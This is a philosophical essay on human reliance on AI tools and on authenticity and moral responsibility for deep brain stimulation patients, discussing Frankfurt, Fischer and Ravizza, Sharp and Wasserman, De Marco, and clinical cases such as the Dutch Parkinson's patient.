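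*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that marks AI involvement in the text itself. According to TUN's *New Tool Reveals How Students Really Use AI to Write*, the marks look like eraser debris, tape and smudges, and are added so that a teacher can see how a student worked with the AI. The design drew on a study of how 21 instructors review students' writing.

Even with better records, people may disagree about what they mean. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to assess the same students' conversations with a chatbot. The two assessors saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, yet one gave a student's assignment 0 and the other left its score at 100. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a record can show where a judgment came from but not whether the person understood it and can defend it.

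### Reliance at work

Much less is known about people who use AI in their jobs. Ye discusses the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where one group of reviewers had to assess papers without using language models. The organizers used hidden prompts to catch violations, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Evidently some experts used AI for a task that required their own judgment, even though it was forbidden. But a hidden prompt detects only that a model was involved, not whether the reviewer let it write the whole assessment or checked every criticism and agreed.

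AI use at work can also be hard to observe. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarize and translate. They often hid this from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy or careless. An employer who studied only the official software would miss much of this use.

Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study of endoscopists (doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera) by Budzyń and colleagues. It suggests that regular use of AI can make doctors worse at these examinations when they work without it. The study concerns lost skill rather than how often doctors follow wrong advice, but a doctor who has lost some skill is less able to recognize a bad suggestion.

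It is unclear how often physicians, judges or officials follow a wrong recommendation, and the 80% from the puzzle experiment is a poor guide. Professionals know far more about their cases than the participants knew about the puzzles, and they have more to lose from a mistake. But the participants who best resisted wrong advice learned within seconds whether they were right, which professionals rarely do. Good software also makes fewer errors than a chatbot that is wrong half the time, so its users get less practice at catching errors.

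A hospital could use simulated patients to measure safely how far physicians who consult diagnostic software still decide for themselves. It would plant a few errors in the software's ranked list of diagnoses, then compare physicians who see the list immediately with physicians who have to write down a diagnosis first.

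## Authenticity: whose values a decision expresses

Even a physician who catches every planted error could be pursuing goals that came from her software. Suppose the software always lists the most dangerous conditions first, and after a year she orders far more scans for low-risk patients than she used to. She checks each diagnosis and can give a sensible reason for each scan. Whether these decisions express her agency depends on whether the new caution is her own.

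Philosophers call a choice or trait authentic when it is truly the person's own, but they disagree about what makes a choice authentic. Deep brain stimulation makes the disagreement concrete because a patient can have a preference only while the device is on. Mr. B., for example, liked Johnny Cash only during stimulation.

### Four accounts

One account holds that each person has a true self, and that a choice is authentic if it fits that self. People have to discover their true self, and they can be wrong about it. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, call this view essentialist and note that its critics regard the hidden self as a fiction. On this view, the fact that a preference exists only while a brain stimulator is on doesn't show whether the preference is authentic. The stimulation may have relieved an illness that was hiding the preference,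 or it may have added something foreign.

Self-creation accounts, which come from existentialist philosophy, deny that there is a fixed self to discover. On these accounts, a trait is someone's own if they choose to be a person who has it. The trait's origin doesn't matter, so a preference that depends on a device can qualify as easily as any other. But Mr. B. would have to adopt his love of Cash as part of who he wants to be, not just have it. Perhaps he did so when he started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

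According to reflective endorsement accounts, a person adopts a desire by endorsing it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting to gamble, from second-order volitions, which are wants about which desires should move one to act. A gambler who wishes he were rid of the urge has the desire but does not identify with it. The desire is fully his if he wholeheartedly wants it to move him, with no unresolved conflict. By this test, a preference that exists only during stimulation is authentic during stimulation, provided the patient endorses it at the time. This is worrying because the stimulation may also have produced the endorsement.

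Gerald Dworkin's account helps with this problem by requiring procedural independence, meaning that manipulation, deception or similar influences have not undermined the person's reflection. David DeGrazia, whose view Pugh and colleagues describe, excludes any endorsement that results mainly from influences the person would find alienating after careful thought. Mr. B.'s taste probably meets both conditions, since he could think about it calmly, while a manic patient's enthusiasm for gambling probably meets neither.

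On narrative accounts, a trait is a person's own if it makes sense as part of their life story. Marya Schechtman, as de Haan and colleagues summarize her view, sets two limits on such a story. The person must be able to explain the main events of their life and why they acted as they did, and the story must fit the observable facts. Françoise Baylis adds that people build these stories together with others, in a particular body and society. She thinks deep brain stimulation threatens someone's identity only if it leaves them unable to contribute meaningfully to their own story.

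A preference that depends on a device can pass the narrative test if the patient can explain it, for instance by saying that he chose the treatment and it gave him a love of music. De Haan and colleagues object that the test is too easy to pass. "This is a side effect" and "this is who I really am" can both fit the facts, and the test gives no way to choose between them. A patient might then work on his story when his doctors should be changing the device's settings.

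| Account | A preference is authentic if | When it exists only while the device is on |
|---|---|---|
| True self | It fits a self that already exists | Authentic only if the device revealed it rather than created it |
| Self-creation | The person chooses to be someone who has it | Authentic if the person adopts it |
| Reflective endorsement | The person wants it to move them to act | Authentic while endorsed, unless the device undermined their reflection |
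| Narrative or relational | It has an intelligible place in a life story that fits the facts | Authentic if the person can explain it and still helps to shape the story |

None of the four treats a preference as inauthentic just because it depends on a device. That seems right, since many people are patient or cheerful only when they have slept, and we still regard those traits as their own.

### The Dutch patient's choice

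While competent and off stimulation, the Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease chose to be manic and able to move rather than sane and severely disabled. The authenticity of that choice should be judged separately from the authenticity of the desires he would have while manic.

The choice does fairly well on most of the accounts. It passes the endorsement test because he understood both options and wanted his desire for movement to decide between them. It also makes sense as part of a story about a man who could not bear to be confined to bed. Whether it fitted a true self depends on what he valued before he became ill, which the published discussions of his case don't establish. It is hardest to classify as self-creation, because he used his freedom to enter a state in which he could no longer shape himself.

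The manic desires have a weaker claim to be authentic. He accepted the mania so that he could move, but this did not mean he endorsed the grand plans and spending that came with it. Once manic, he might have endorsed them wholeheartedly, and on Frankfurt's test alone that would make them his own. Dworkin's condition would rule them out, and so would Baylis's, because a man in that state has little control over where his story goes.

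Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, argues that the patient faced a dilemma between authenticity and autonomy. He was competent to make his own treatment decisions only without stimulation, but he may have felt more like himself with it. Kraemer suggests it is possible that he chose stimulation for this reason, and because he found his life without it alienating. If so, he could not be autonomous and feel authentic at the same time.

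Other patients make this possibility easier to believe. *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) discusses people with Parkinson's disease who reacted to stimulation in opposite ways. An accountant felt that he had been asleep for years and was now taking his life back. A journalist could move much better but felt like a machine, because fighting the disease had given her a purpose. So better health does not always make a patient feel more authentic.

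Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading of the Dutch case is speculative because it is based on an interpretation of what the patient did, whereas a claim about authenticity would need his own testimony. Richter also points out that Walter Glannon discusses the same case in terms of autonomy, and sees such a discrepancy between interpretations as a problem.

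Richter is right about this patient, who had an obvious reason to choose stimulation, since he could not leave his bed without it. Kraemer's explanation isn't needed to make sense of the choice. But Kraemer offers it only as a possibility, and that is enough for the conceptual point. Feeling like oneself and being able to weigh a decision are different, so a device could improve one while damaging the other.

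Testimony also wouldn't settle as much as Richter implies. If the patient had said while manic that he had never felt more like himself, his doctors would have had to ask whether the mania was the reason. De Haan and colleagues compare such patients to drunk people, who are unlikely to see their drunkenness as a problem while it lasts.

### Glannon on giving up one's autonomy

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon describes the Dutch patient's decision as a paradox, because he autonomously chose a treatment that would take away his capacity to decide whether to continue it. The decision resembles an advance directive, in which someone states how doctors should treat them if they develop dementia. But a person with dementia loses competence gradually and permanently, whereas the patient would lose his as soon as the stimulator was on and could recover it if someone turned it off.

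Glannon concludes that the doctors should use this reversibility by offering, when the patient makes his choice, to stop the stimulation at a later date so that he can reconsider while competent. If he competently refuses that offer too, they should respect his refusal. This is a good safeguard, although at each review he would be immobile and suffering, and most likely to give the same answer.

Glannon also asks whether someone can benefit from a treatment that disrupts his life story so badly that he seems to become a different person. He thinks the Dutch patient could, because even while manic he would probably remember being unable to move and would feel the relief. Glannon uses Ronald Dworkin's (not Gerald Dworkin's) distinction between experiential interests, which concern how life feels, and critical interests, which concern a person's wider values and commitments. He argues that this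 patient's experiential interest in moving again takes priority.

Not everyone would rank them that way. Glannon mentions Sigmund Freud, who had painful oral cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end, because he wanted to think clearly. The Dutch patient may also have had critical interests at stake on both sides, since a man can value his independence as a commitment and not only for how it feels.

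In *Philosophical reflections on therapeutic brain stimulation*, Glannon (2014) applies a form of the endorsement account to stimulation in general. If stimulation produces mental states that the person endorses as the real source of their actions, those actions are autonomous and the person can be responsible for them. Mania fails this test because it doesn't fit what a healthy person would persistently endorse.

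The word "healthy" makes Glannon's test easier to apply, but it also makes the test depend on a standard from outside the patient. The test works for mania, where few people would dispute that standard, but it is less useful for Mr. B., who became talkative and assertive, because healthy people differ widely in both traits.

### Continuity over time

Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill think philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a patient's life story continues smoothly. Pugh and colleagues read them as assessing the true self at a given moment, without asking whether it matches the person's past. Someone who has had severe OCD for decades might best preserve the continuity of her story by keeping her compulsions, but she might express her true self better without them. On this view, people can express their true selves more or less fully, and a radical change can help them do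 so more fully.

The example is a convincing objection to the view that a trait is authentic merely because it has lasted. But Pugh and colleagues find a gap in the positive view. If history is irrelevant, we can test one of a person's present values only against their other present values, which the device may also have altered.

Their own account makes a person's history matter again. On this view, the true self consists of values and rational beliefs that support one another, and a change is authentic if the person can make sense of it in light of something they already valued. Their example is Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts showed him that he would die alone and despised, which moved him only because he already thought that would be a bad way to die. He could change a great deal, but not everything at once, just as sailors at sea can replace a raft plank by plank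 but always need something to stand on.

On the coherence account, changes caused by electrodes can also be authentic. If a woman with anorexia agrees to DBS because she wants to stop wanting to be thin, the weakening of that desire makes sense given what she already wanted. Mr. B.'s relief from OCD is authentic for the same reason. He had not asked to become a Johnny Cash fan, but Pugh and colleagues think an alien trait is a problem only if it conflicts with the person's own values.

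They are more concerned about changes in the values themselves. They contrast a 70-year-old man who developed unwanted sexual urges under stimulation with patients who become apathetic. The man could still weigh the urges against the benefits of treatment. An apathetic patient might agree to continue because he no longer cares about being apathetic, so his doctors can learn much less from his consent.

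The coherence account has trouble with a person who has two internally consistent sets of values. Some people with anorexia describe having two equally authentic selves. Any value such a person used to choose between the two would already belong to one of them. For cases like this, Nyholm and O'Neill suggest favoring the set of values that falls within the range people generally recognize as reasonable.

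Pugh and colleagues reply that authenticity is supposed to protect individuality, so it is odd to measure it by what other people value. They warn that doctors could override patients for their own good while claiming to respect their true selves. A second article, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017), advises families to let patients work out for themselves what shared values mean to them, because patients can feel alienated when others impose values on them.

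### People find what they approve of

Psychological research gives another reason to be careful with claims about the true self. Pugh and colleagues cite a review by George Newman and others, which found that people tend to identify the true self with a person's good features, especially morally good ones, whether they are judging others or themselves. People also tend to think of these features as deep, biological and unchanging.

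This weakens "he has become more himself" as evidence, though it doesn't show that true selves are good or that they exist. People would tend to say the same about any change they welcomed, whether or not it fitted anything deeper in the person. Most people would approve of recovering from a severe illness, so some of the OCD patients who told de Haan and colleagues that they had become more themselves may have been reporting that approval.

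The same formula that measures the strength of "I decided that" applies here. The following rates are invented.

| Type of change | Patients who say "more me" if the change is theirs | Patients who say it if it isn't | Ratio | Probability after "more me", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Unwelcome | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |

A patient's judgment about whether a change is authentic is most informative when it conflicts with what she would like to be true. De Haan and colleagues note that a patient can dislike a change and still think it expresses who she is, or like it and find it alien. A doctor should take either judgment more seriously than a happy patient's remark that she is finally herself.

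The finding could also explain why Mr. B. and his wife disagreed about whether he was still himself, since he liked his new confidence and she disliked parts of it. They could disagree about this without either being mistaken about any fact.

Nyholm and O'Neill could reply that this isn't a bias, because they think what counts as part of the true self depends partly on what a person values. They may be right about the concept. But if so, calling a change authentic partly expresses approval of it, and doctors can't also use that judgment as independent evidence that the change is good.

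### Asking in both states

If a patient's values may depend on the stimulator, doctors could ask for a treatment decision with it on and again with it off. Meier and D’Sa (2025) propose this in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* as a way to obtain more authentic choices. They distinguish threshold effects of stimulation, which change whether a patient is competent to decide, from supra-threshold effects, which change what a competent patient chooses.

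For threshold effects, Meier and D'Sa propose that when a patient with a stimulator seems unable to decide, doctors should change the device's state at least once and see whether that helps. They base this on the law in England and Wales, which requires all practicable steps to help a person decide. Their hypothetical patient, Margaret, has a stimulator that controls her epilepsy. She can weigh a complex decision only when the device is on, unlike the Dutch patient, who could decide only when his was off.

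When the device's effects exceed the threshold, doctors would offer a competent patient a second consultation with the device in the other state, on or off. They would first wait for the effects of the earlier state to wear off, which can take a few hours. Patients could refuse the second consultation without losing the right to decide. Meier and D'Sa consider the procedure less suitable for people whose stimulators treat psychiatric illness, because switching the device off could cause extreme distress or danger.

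They see no need to look further if the patient gives the same answer twice. That is a reasonable rule for a busy clinic, but matching answers don't prove that the stimulation had no influence. Its effects can outlast the current, as the Australian factory supervisor's mania showed. Patients also usually remember their first answer and may want to be consistent.

If the answers differ, Meier and D'Sa list five ways to proceed.

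| Strategy | Reason for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the patient's usual state | She will probably live with the result in that state | The settings may change later |
| Follow the latest choice | She has had the most time and information | It may reflect a state she is rarely in |
| Follow the earliest choice | It usually comes from her normal state | She has had the least time to think, and the law lets competent patients change their minds |
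| Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other | She may reach agreement with herself | It takes a lot of time, and she always reads the reasons in one state or the other |
| Redesign the options until she picks the same one in both states | It removes the conflict | Medicine may offer no such option, or she may be left with little real choice |

They don't say which strategy is best, because that would require choosing a theory of authenticity. They also reject the assumption that the "off" choice is the authentic one, since a stimulator can become part of someone's identity over time.

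### Which state should decide

Another of their invented patients, Ruth, has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Surgeons can make her more comfortable with a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place, or attempt a harder one to remove it. She is competent to decide whether her stimulator is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she chooses the simple operation because the risks and recovery of the harder one seem too much to bear. With it off, she feels more confident and leans toward the harder one.

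The surgeons could ask Ruth, once with her stimulator on and once with it off, in which state she should make the decision. If she gives the same answer both times, they have a good reason to follow the decision she makes in that state. The Dutch patient's case may have been like this, since he chose stimulation while it was off and probably would not have asked to stop it while manic. But Ruth might trust her present judgment each time. Meier and D'Sa accept that she then has no neutral standpoint from which to compare the two sets of reasons, because her stimulator is always either on or off.

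A doctor or relative could try to judge which choice fits her life better. Meier and D'Sa doubt that a doctor would know her well enough, and involving a relative would require her consent. The relative would also probably think that the choice they preferred was the one that expressed her true self.

However, part of Ruth's disagreement with herself is about facts, which can be checked without a neutral standpoint. If she thinks while the device is on that she has almost no chance of surviving the operation, the surgeons can compare this with their results for similar patients. Her forecast that recovery would be unbearable is harder to dismiss, because she would probably spend the recovery with the device on and her mood low. The gloomier forecast may therefore be more accurate, so her doctors should first look for settings that control her movement without lowering her mood.

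Any remaining disagreement would be about how much risk a longer life is worth. Which of Ruth's views should prevail can't be settled merely by whether the device is on or off. In practice, the law would follow her latest competent decision, so whoever scheduled her last appointment and chose whether the device would be on for it could determine the outcome. It would be fairer to have Ruth agree, both with the device on and with it off, on how the final decision will be made before anyone asks her for it.

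### A view learned from an assistant

An AI assistant has no equivalent of Ruth's second consultation. If someone comes to favor standardized testing after writing an essay with a biased assistant, as people did in the experiments on suggested text, she will still favor it after she closes the laptop. The question is then whether the view can be her own, given how she acquired it.

On the true-self account, her view is authentic if it fits what she already cared about, such as fair treatment for poor students. The assistant would then have helped her discover her view. On the self-creation account, her view is authentic only if she took a position rather than drifted into one, which is doubtful if she was only completing sentences.

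For Frankfurt, the view is hers if she now endorses it wholeheartedly. DeGrazia's condition is harder to meet, because it depends on how she would react if she learned that a company had set the assistant to argue for one side. The view isn't yet hers if she would feel used and want to start again, but it may be if she wouldn't mind and would still think the arguments were good.

The narrative account has a particular difficulty with AI. A person with an implant knows that she had surgery and can include it in her story. The writer may sincerely say that she thought about testing for an afternoon and changed her mind, leaving out the assistant because she didn't notice its influence. Her story would be coherent but wrong about how she came to change her mind.

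### Through reasons or around them

Whether a person's view is authentic seems to depend on how the influence behind it works. It can't depend on whether the view came from someone else, because people get most of their views from others. An influence works through a person's reasons if it gives her a consideration to assess and would lose its effect if she judged that consideration to be bad. It bypasses her reasons if it would have the same effect whatever she thought of it.

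Pugh and colleagues similarly distinguish talking therapy, which engages with a patient's thinking, from drugs and deep brain stimulation (DBS), which change mood directly. They expect patients to find direct changes alienating more often, but not always, because a patient's reasons for accepting the treatment can make the change intelligible. Like talking therapy, a chatbot's argument engages with a person's thinking.

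Selection and ranking are harder to place. Suppose the physician's software lists a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) first. This can influence her in several ways:

- **The evidence shown.** She reads an entry about a swollen leg and judges that it matters. This works through reasons.
- **The rank as advice.** She takes first place to mean that the software considers a clot most likely. This also works through reasons if she has some idea how reliable the software is and what the order means.
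- **The position itself.** The first item attracts more attention, as it might in any list. This bypasses her reasons.
- **The evidence left out.** She can't assess an entry she doesn't know about, so the filter can determine her conclusion even if she reasons perfectly from the rest.

A hospital could measure the effect of position by showing physicians lists in random order and telling them the order is random. First place would then carry no information, so any remaining preference for the top item would have bypassed their reasons. In the essay experiments, warning writers about the AI's bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. The influence may have bypassed their judgment, but a biased source can also give good arguments, and a writer who finds them convincing has no reason to abandon them after a warning.

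Omission is the most serious of these for authenticity, because it leaves no trace in the physician's reasoning. Textbooks and colleagues also leave things out, so omission can't be wrong in itself. Its effect on authenticity depends on whether she can find out how the selection works and look beyond it. Richter proposes that a patient may leave some choices of goals to a brain device as long as the patient can comprehend, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. Richter also notes that systems that rank information by relevance work with a limited set of conditions and miss much of the real situation. The physician only partly meets Richter's standard. She can challenge the filter by opening the full record, but she may not understand why it dropped an entry, and she would have to suspect a gap before she looked.

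The same distinction applies to her growing caution. If she asked for dangerous conditions to come first because she feared missing them, she chose the change, as the anorexia patient did. If the vendor set the order without telling her, and seeing frightening diagnoses every day made her more anxious, the caution is harder to call her own. She could still make it hers by learning how the list works, checking how many of her scans found anything, and deciding that she wants to be this careful.

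### Whether authenticity is needed at all

Some people think the concept of authenticity should be dropped. Pugh and colleagues quote James Hughes, who thinks the real question about medication for attention disorders is whether it makes people happier and better able to achieve their goals. De Haan and colleagues attribute a similar view about DBS to Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer, who think the decisive ethical question is whether patients themselves regard the changes as good or bad. If a patient is competent and better off, asking further about her true self may only give others an excuse to interfere.

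Pugh and colleagues reply that achieving a goal may do less for someone's well-being if the goal doesn't express their character. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought it valuable for people to live in their own way even when it isn't the best way. A sceptic could answer that living in one's own way is just one more thing some people want, and that it's enough to count it as part of their welfare.

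A better reply is that Hughes's test can't be applied when the intervention changes the person's goals. A stimulator that made Ruth indifferent to a longer life could make her very good at achieving what she then wanted. Someone would have to decide which of her goals to count before judging whether it had helped her. Her happiness wouldn't settle this unless happiness were all that mattered to her, and her autonomy wouldn't settle it if she were competent in both states.

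But the sceptic is right about many ordinary cases. The man with unwanted sexual urges kept his values, so he could weigh the urges against his improved movement without any theory of the self. Likewise, when an assistant hides an entry the physician would have wanted to see, she can object that it misled her, whether or not the resulting diagnosis was authentically hers.

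## When a person is to blame for an act a device helped shape

People can deserve blame for acts that conflict with their deepest values, such as a lie they regret even while telling it. So even if we knew whether Mr. B.'s confidence or the physician's caution was authentic, we wouldn't know whether either of them was to blame for what they did. Moral responsibility usually depends on two other conditions. The person must have had enough control over the act (the control condition), and must have known, or been in a position where they should have known, what they were doing and what would probably follow (the knowledge condition).

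*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) gives the example of Sam, who punches Alex during an argument and then says he didn't mean to. Sam is still to blame, because he controls his arm and should know that a punch hurts. A muscle spasm would excuse him by removing his control. He would also have an excuse if he had hit Alex while stretching, after Alex had crept up beside him, because he couldn't have foreseen the harm.

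A brain device can interfere with either condition. Scientific American's *It's Not My Fault, My Brain Implant Made Me Do It* mentions a DBS patient, Mr. X, who saw his doctors turn into Italian chefs. If he had pushed one of them out of the room, thinking he was an intruder, he would have controlled his arms but not known what he was doing. A patient with a stimulation-induced urge to gamble may know what he is doing but have too little control over it.

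### Why stimulation alone is not an excuse

According to Glannon (2014), in *Neural Prosthetics, Behavior Control and Criminal Responsibility*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible only when they act from their own mechanisms, free from the influence of drugs, brainwashing or electrical stimulation. Read literally, this would excuse patients with deep brain stimulation for everything they did with the device on, even a man who stole a wallet after the device stopped his tremor.

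Roskies (2015) explains in *Agency and intervention* why that can't be right. In a thought experiment that goes back to Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors the brain of a man named Harry and will force a particular decision on him if he is about to make a different one. If the neuroscientist steps in, Harry seems not to be responsible. If Harry makes that decision unprompted, he does seem responsible, even though he couldn't have done otherwise. This contrast can make it seem that the intervention determines whether he is responsible.

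Roskies then changes the story so that a damaged connection in Harry's brain stops his decisions from reaching his muscles. A helpful neuroscientist detects each decision on one side of the damage and sends a pulse to the other side. The neuroscientist intervenes in Harry's brain every time Harry acts, but this restores his agency, and he is as responsible as anyone else.

She concludes that we should look at how an intervention affects a person's capacities, as we do with a disease. She asks, among other things, whether the person formed the intention in the normal way, acted for reasons, held rationally formed beliefs, could reassess the intention, and could hold back. Some of these capacities may be intact and others impaired, so a patient's responsibility can be reduced without disappearing.

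### Guidance control and the manic patient

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires guidance control. This means that the process that leads to the act, which they call the mechanism, must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons.

Responding to reasons also has two parts. The mechanism must be receptive: it must recognize reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern other people can understand. It must also be reactive, or able to turn a recognized reason into action. Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for reactivity than for receptivity. It is enough that in some possible situation, with the same mechanism at work, the person would have acted differently because there was a good reason to.

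We can apply the theory to the Dutch patient who became manic and ran into debt. To judge his receptiveness, we would keep his mania the same and vary his reasons to stop. For example, we would ask whether he would have seen a reason to stop if his bank had warned him that he would lose his house. A man with delusions of grandeur might have dismissed the warning because he expected to be rich soon. If he would have dismissed every such warning, he wasn't receptive, and he wasn't to blame for the debts.

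A different manic patient might hide his receipts from his wife. This suggests that he sees a reason not to spend the money, or at least knows that she does. It is harder to establish whether he can act on that reason. Suppose he would have stopped only if someone had pointed a gun at him. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, he is still reactive enough, since they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. This seems too strict, because a patient who would stop only at gunpoint may have no realistic way to resist the urge for the sake of his savings.

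In their account, an agent makes the mechanism his own by taking responsibility for it. He must see himself as the source of the actions it leads to, accept that others may fairly praise or blame him for them, and base both attitudes on appropriate evidence. People do this gradually as they grow up. The Dutch patient had agreed to stimulation to improve his movement, and when he ran up his debts he had no experience of making decisions in a manic state, so it is doubtful that he had made this way of deciding his own.

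He later chose stimulation again while competent and aware of what mania had done to him. That strengthens the case that any later spending came from a mechanism he had accepted. He could still be excused because the mechanism didn't respond to reasons, since Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible only if he has accepted the mechanism and it responds to reasons.

Competence to make a medical decision is separate from responsibility for an act, though discussions of DBS often join the two. Richter quotes Kraemer's description of the Dutch patient under stimulation as both mentally incompetent and not legally accountable. Doctors judge competence before a decision, to find out whether a patient can consent to it, whereas judgments of responsibility concern a past act and the capacities it required. A manic man may be unable to weigh the risks of stimulation against years in a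 nursing home and still understand that he mustn't hit a nurse.

Laura Klaming and Pim Haselager are concerned that deep brain stimulation (DBS) might disrupt some patients' psychological continuity, which is a person's experience of persisting through time as the same person. They are also concerned that this disruption could affect a patient's legal responsibility for harmful behavior and their competence to start, continue or stop treatment.

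A break in personal continuity would raise a problem that guidance control doesn't address. Suppose a patient responds well to reasons while stimulated, swindles a neighbor, and later has the device switched off. If he no longer recognizes himself in the man who did it, he might say that someone else deserves the blame. But he remembers the swindle, still has the money, and has the same body and most of the same habits. Feeling like a different person is weak evidence that he is one, and the feeling can serve his interests. It may matter more for punishment, since harsh treatment meant to reform him would target motives he no longer has.

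### Whether the past matters

Guidance control depends partly on how a person came to have the mechanism that produces their act. On structural views, responsibility depends only on the person's make-up at the time of the act. On the deep-self views described in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, for example, some of a person's motives are privileged, and an act is the person's own if those motives ultimately govern it. On historical views, responsibility also depends on how the motives arose. Talbert explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that someone with a historical view may hold one person responsible but not their psychological twin, even if both produce the same behavior in the same way.

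Philosophers usually argue about this with stories of extreme manipulation. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) discusses one about Beth, an exceptionally sweet person. While she sleeps, a neurosurgeon gives her many of the values of Chuck, a remorseless murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill an unpleasant neighbor, finds that the desire fits her values, endorses it and acts on it. A structural view seems to imply that she is as responsible as Chuck, which most people find hard to accept.

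Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman developed a historical account with DBS patients in mind in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility* (2016). Their main example is generous Jane, who has devoted her life to fighting poverty. A surgeon secretly makes her miserly during an operation, and also makes her approve of being miserly. On their account, she is fully responsible for acts that come from a trait only if she meets two requirements:

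- She is competent, which includes being able to reflect critically, control herself and respond to reasons.
- If she reflected at length on how she got the trait, under a variety of conditions and without anything distorting her reflection, she would not be alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the trait can't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

Jane is less than fully responsible for her miserliness if learning about the surgeon would have turned her against it, even if she never actually reflects on it. Sharp and Wasserman also consider a version of Jane whom the surgeon has altered so thoroughly that no discovery about her past could make her reject the trait. They say that this Jane has lost the capacity for critical reflection and so isn't competent.

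De Marco replies with another version, Sadie, who can still reject her miserliness and still dislikes what the surgeon did. But the surgeon has weakened that dislike enough that, after reflecting, she would keep the trait. De Marco's argument then runs as follows:

1. Sadie is less than fully responsible for her miserly acts, and so is Beth if she too would keep her new desire after learning where it came from.
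2. Both women meet Sharp and Wasserman's requirements.
3. The requirements therefore can't explain why the women are less responsible.
4. What does explain it is that their new values bypassed their capacities for rational control, such as the ability to assess and revise their own values.

A defender of Sharp and Wasserman would probably attack step 2 by saying that the surgeon has distorted Sadie's reflection. De Marco answers that she reflects as well as anyone, and that the surgeon doesn't interfere once the operation is over. The surgeon's intention to produce a certain result can't be the distortion either, because the same change could happen without a surgeon, to someone who passed through a strange electromagnetic field in the Bermuda Triangle. Sharp and Wasserman themselves accept cases like this as reasons not to make responsibility depend on a manipulator.

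Sharp and Wasserman could still call any change distorting if it alters a person's standards without giving her a reason to alter them. That would deal with Sadie's case, but it would also bring De Marco's idea of bypassing into their account under another name. De Marco's criticism seems right to that extent. It is also fairly modest, because Sharp and Wasserman offer a requirement for full responsibility and never said that meeting it is enough.

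Step 1 is more open to doubt, since it relies on an intuition about imaginary people. Someone with a structural view could say that Beth is now a different and worse person, and that we blame her as she is now even though we pity her for her past. Talbert notes that such fanciful stories often take the place of realistic ones about abused children or corrupting surroundings. A man raised to be cruel didn't choose his values either, yet many people would hold him at least partly responsible for his cruelty.

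Sharp and Wasserman object that bypassing views are too demanding, because people acquire many attitudes without exercising rational control and are still responsible for acting on them. De Marco points out that Alfred Mele, a leading defender of such views, agrees that bypassing alone isn't enough to excuse someone. Under Mele's condition, a person is excused only if her implanted values are very recent and her old values would have kept her from even wanting to do such a thing. She must also have been as responsible for her old values as anyone can be, and unable to act otherwise except by acting on other implanted values that clashed with them.

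Few, if any, DBS patients would meet all of those conditions. De Marco suggests that a less extreme change might still reduce responsibility. The person could become fully responsible again by assessing the new trait with her own capacities, using values she held before the change.

The dispute over history matters little for the Dutch patient, who wasn't competent and so had an excuse on most accounts. It matters more for patients who stay competent but develop new desires. Suppose a careful man starts to gamble under stimulation. Nobody warned him of the risk, and he would not mind if he learned where the desire came from. He meets Sharp and Wasserman's requirements for responsibility, but on De Marco's view his responsibility may still be reduced, because he had no chance to consider the change beforehand. The lack of a warning therefore matters more for De Marco than for Sharp and Wasserman,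 who treat it, like an abrupt change, only as evidence that he might reject the desire.

Stimulation might also remove a restraint. Perhaps the man always wanted to gamble, and the device took away the caution that held him back. His desire would then have an ordinary history. In *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, De Marco (2021) argues that views concerned with how people acquired the attitudes behind an act need revising to cover manipulation by deletion. Clinicians often can't tell whether a stimulator has added an urge or removed a restraint, so a theory that treated the two very differently would be hard to apply.

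### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid a crash and still be to blame for it, because he chose to drink and knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. Blame for the later act traces back to an earlier one, provided that the person had control then and could have foreseen roughly what would follow.

Accepting an implant is rarely a blameworthy choice. Stimulation makes a minority of Parkinson's patients manic, but a patient who takes that risk to walk again has done nothing wrong. A precaution he neglected is a more promising basis for blame. If his doctor had warned him about reckless spending and suggested that his wife hold the bank cards for the first few months, refusing would have been careless. He would then be partly to blame for debts he ran up while manic, but his fault would be carelessness, which is less serious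 than knowingly ruining his family.

Tracing fails if nobody could have foreseen the effect. If doctors had never heard of stimulation causing gambling, their patient could not have planned for it. A general warning that "your personality may change" hardly helps the patient plan, because it doesn't suggest any particular precaution. Blaming the patient because of that warning would be like blaming parents for a child's crime because they knew that children can turn out badly.

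Blame is harder to trace to an earlier choice when a device keeps learning after the patient consents. Tesink and colleagues' imaginary patient X knew that her stimulator would adapt to her brain, but not that it would start to stimulate her reward circuits. Her consent can't make her blameworthy for what she does in the resulting euphoria. If she later notices that she has become impulsive and has a clear-headed day on which she could call the clinic, blame for what she does afterwards may trace to her choice not to call. But the device may have affected that choice too. The Australian factory supervisor was already manic when he refused to come back for an adjustment. Blame can be traced only to a choice made with adequate control, so investigators need to know roughly when the device began to impair the person's judgment.

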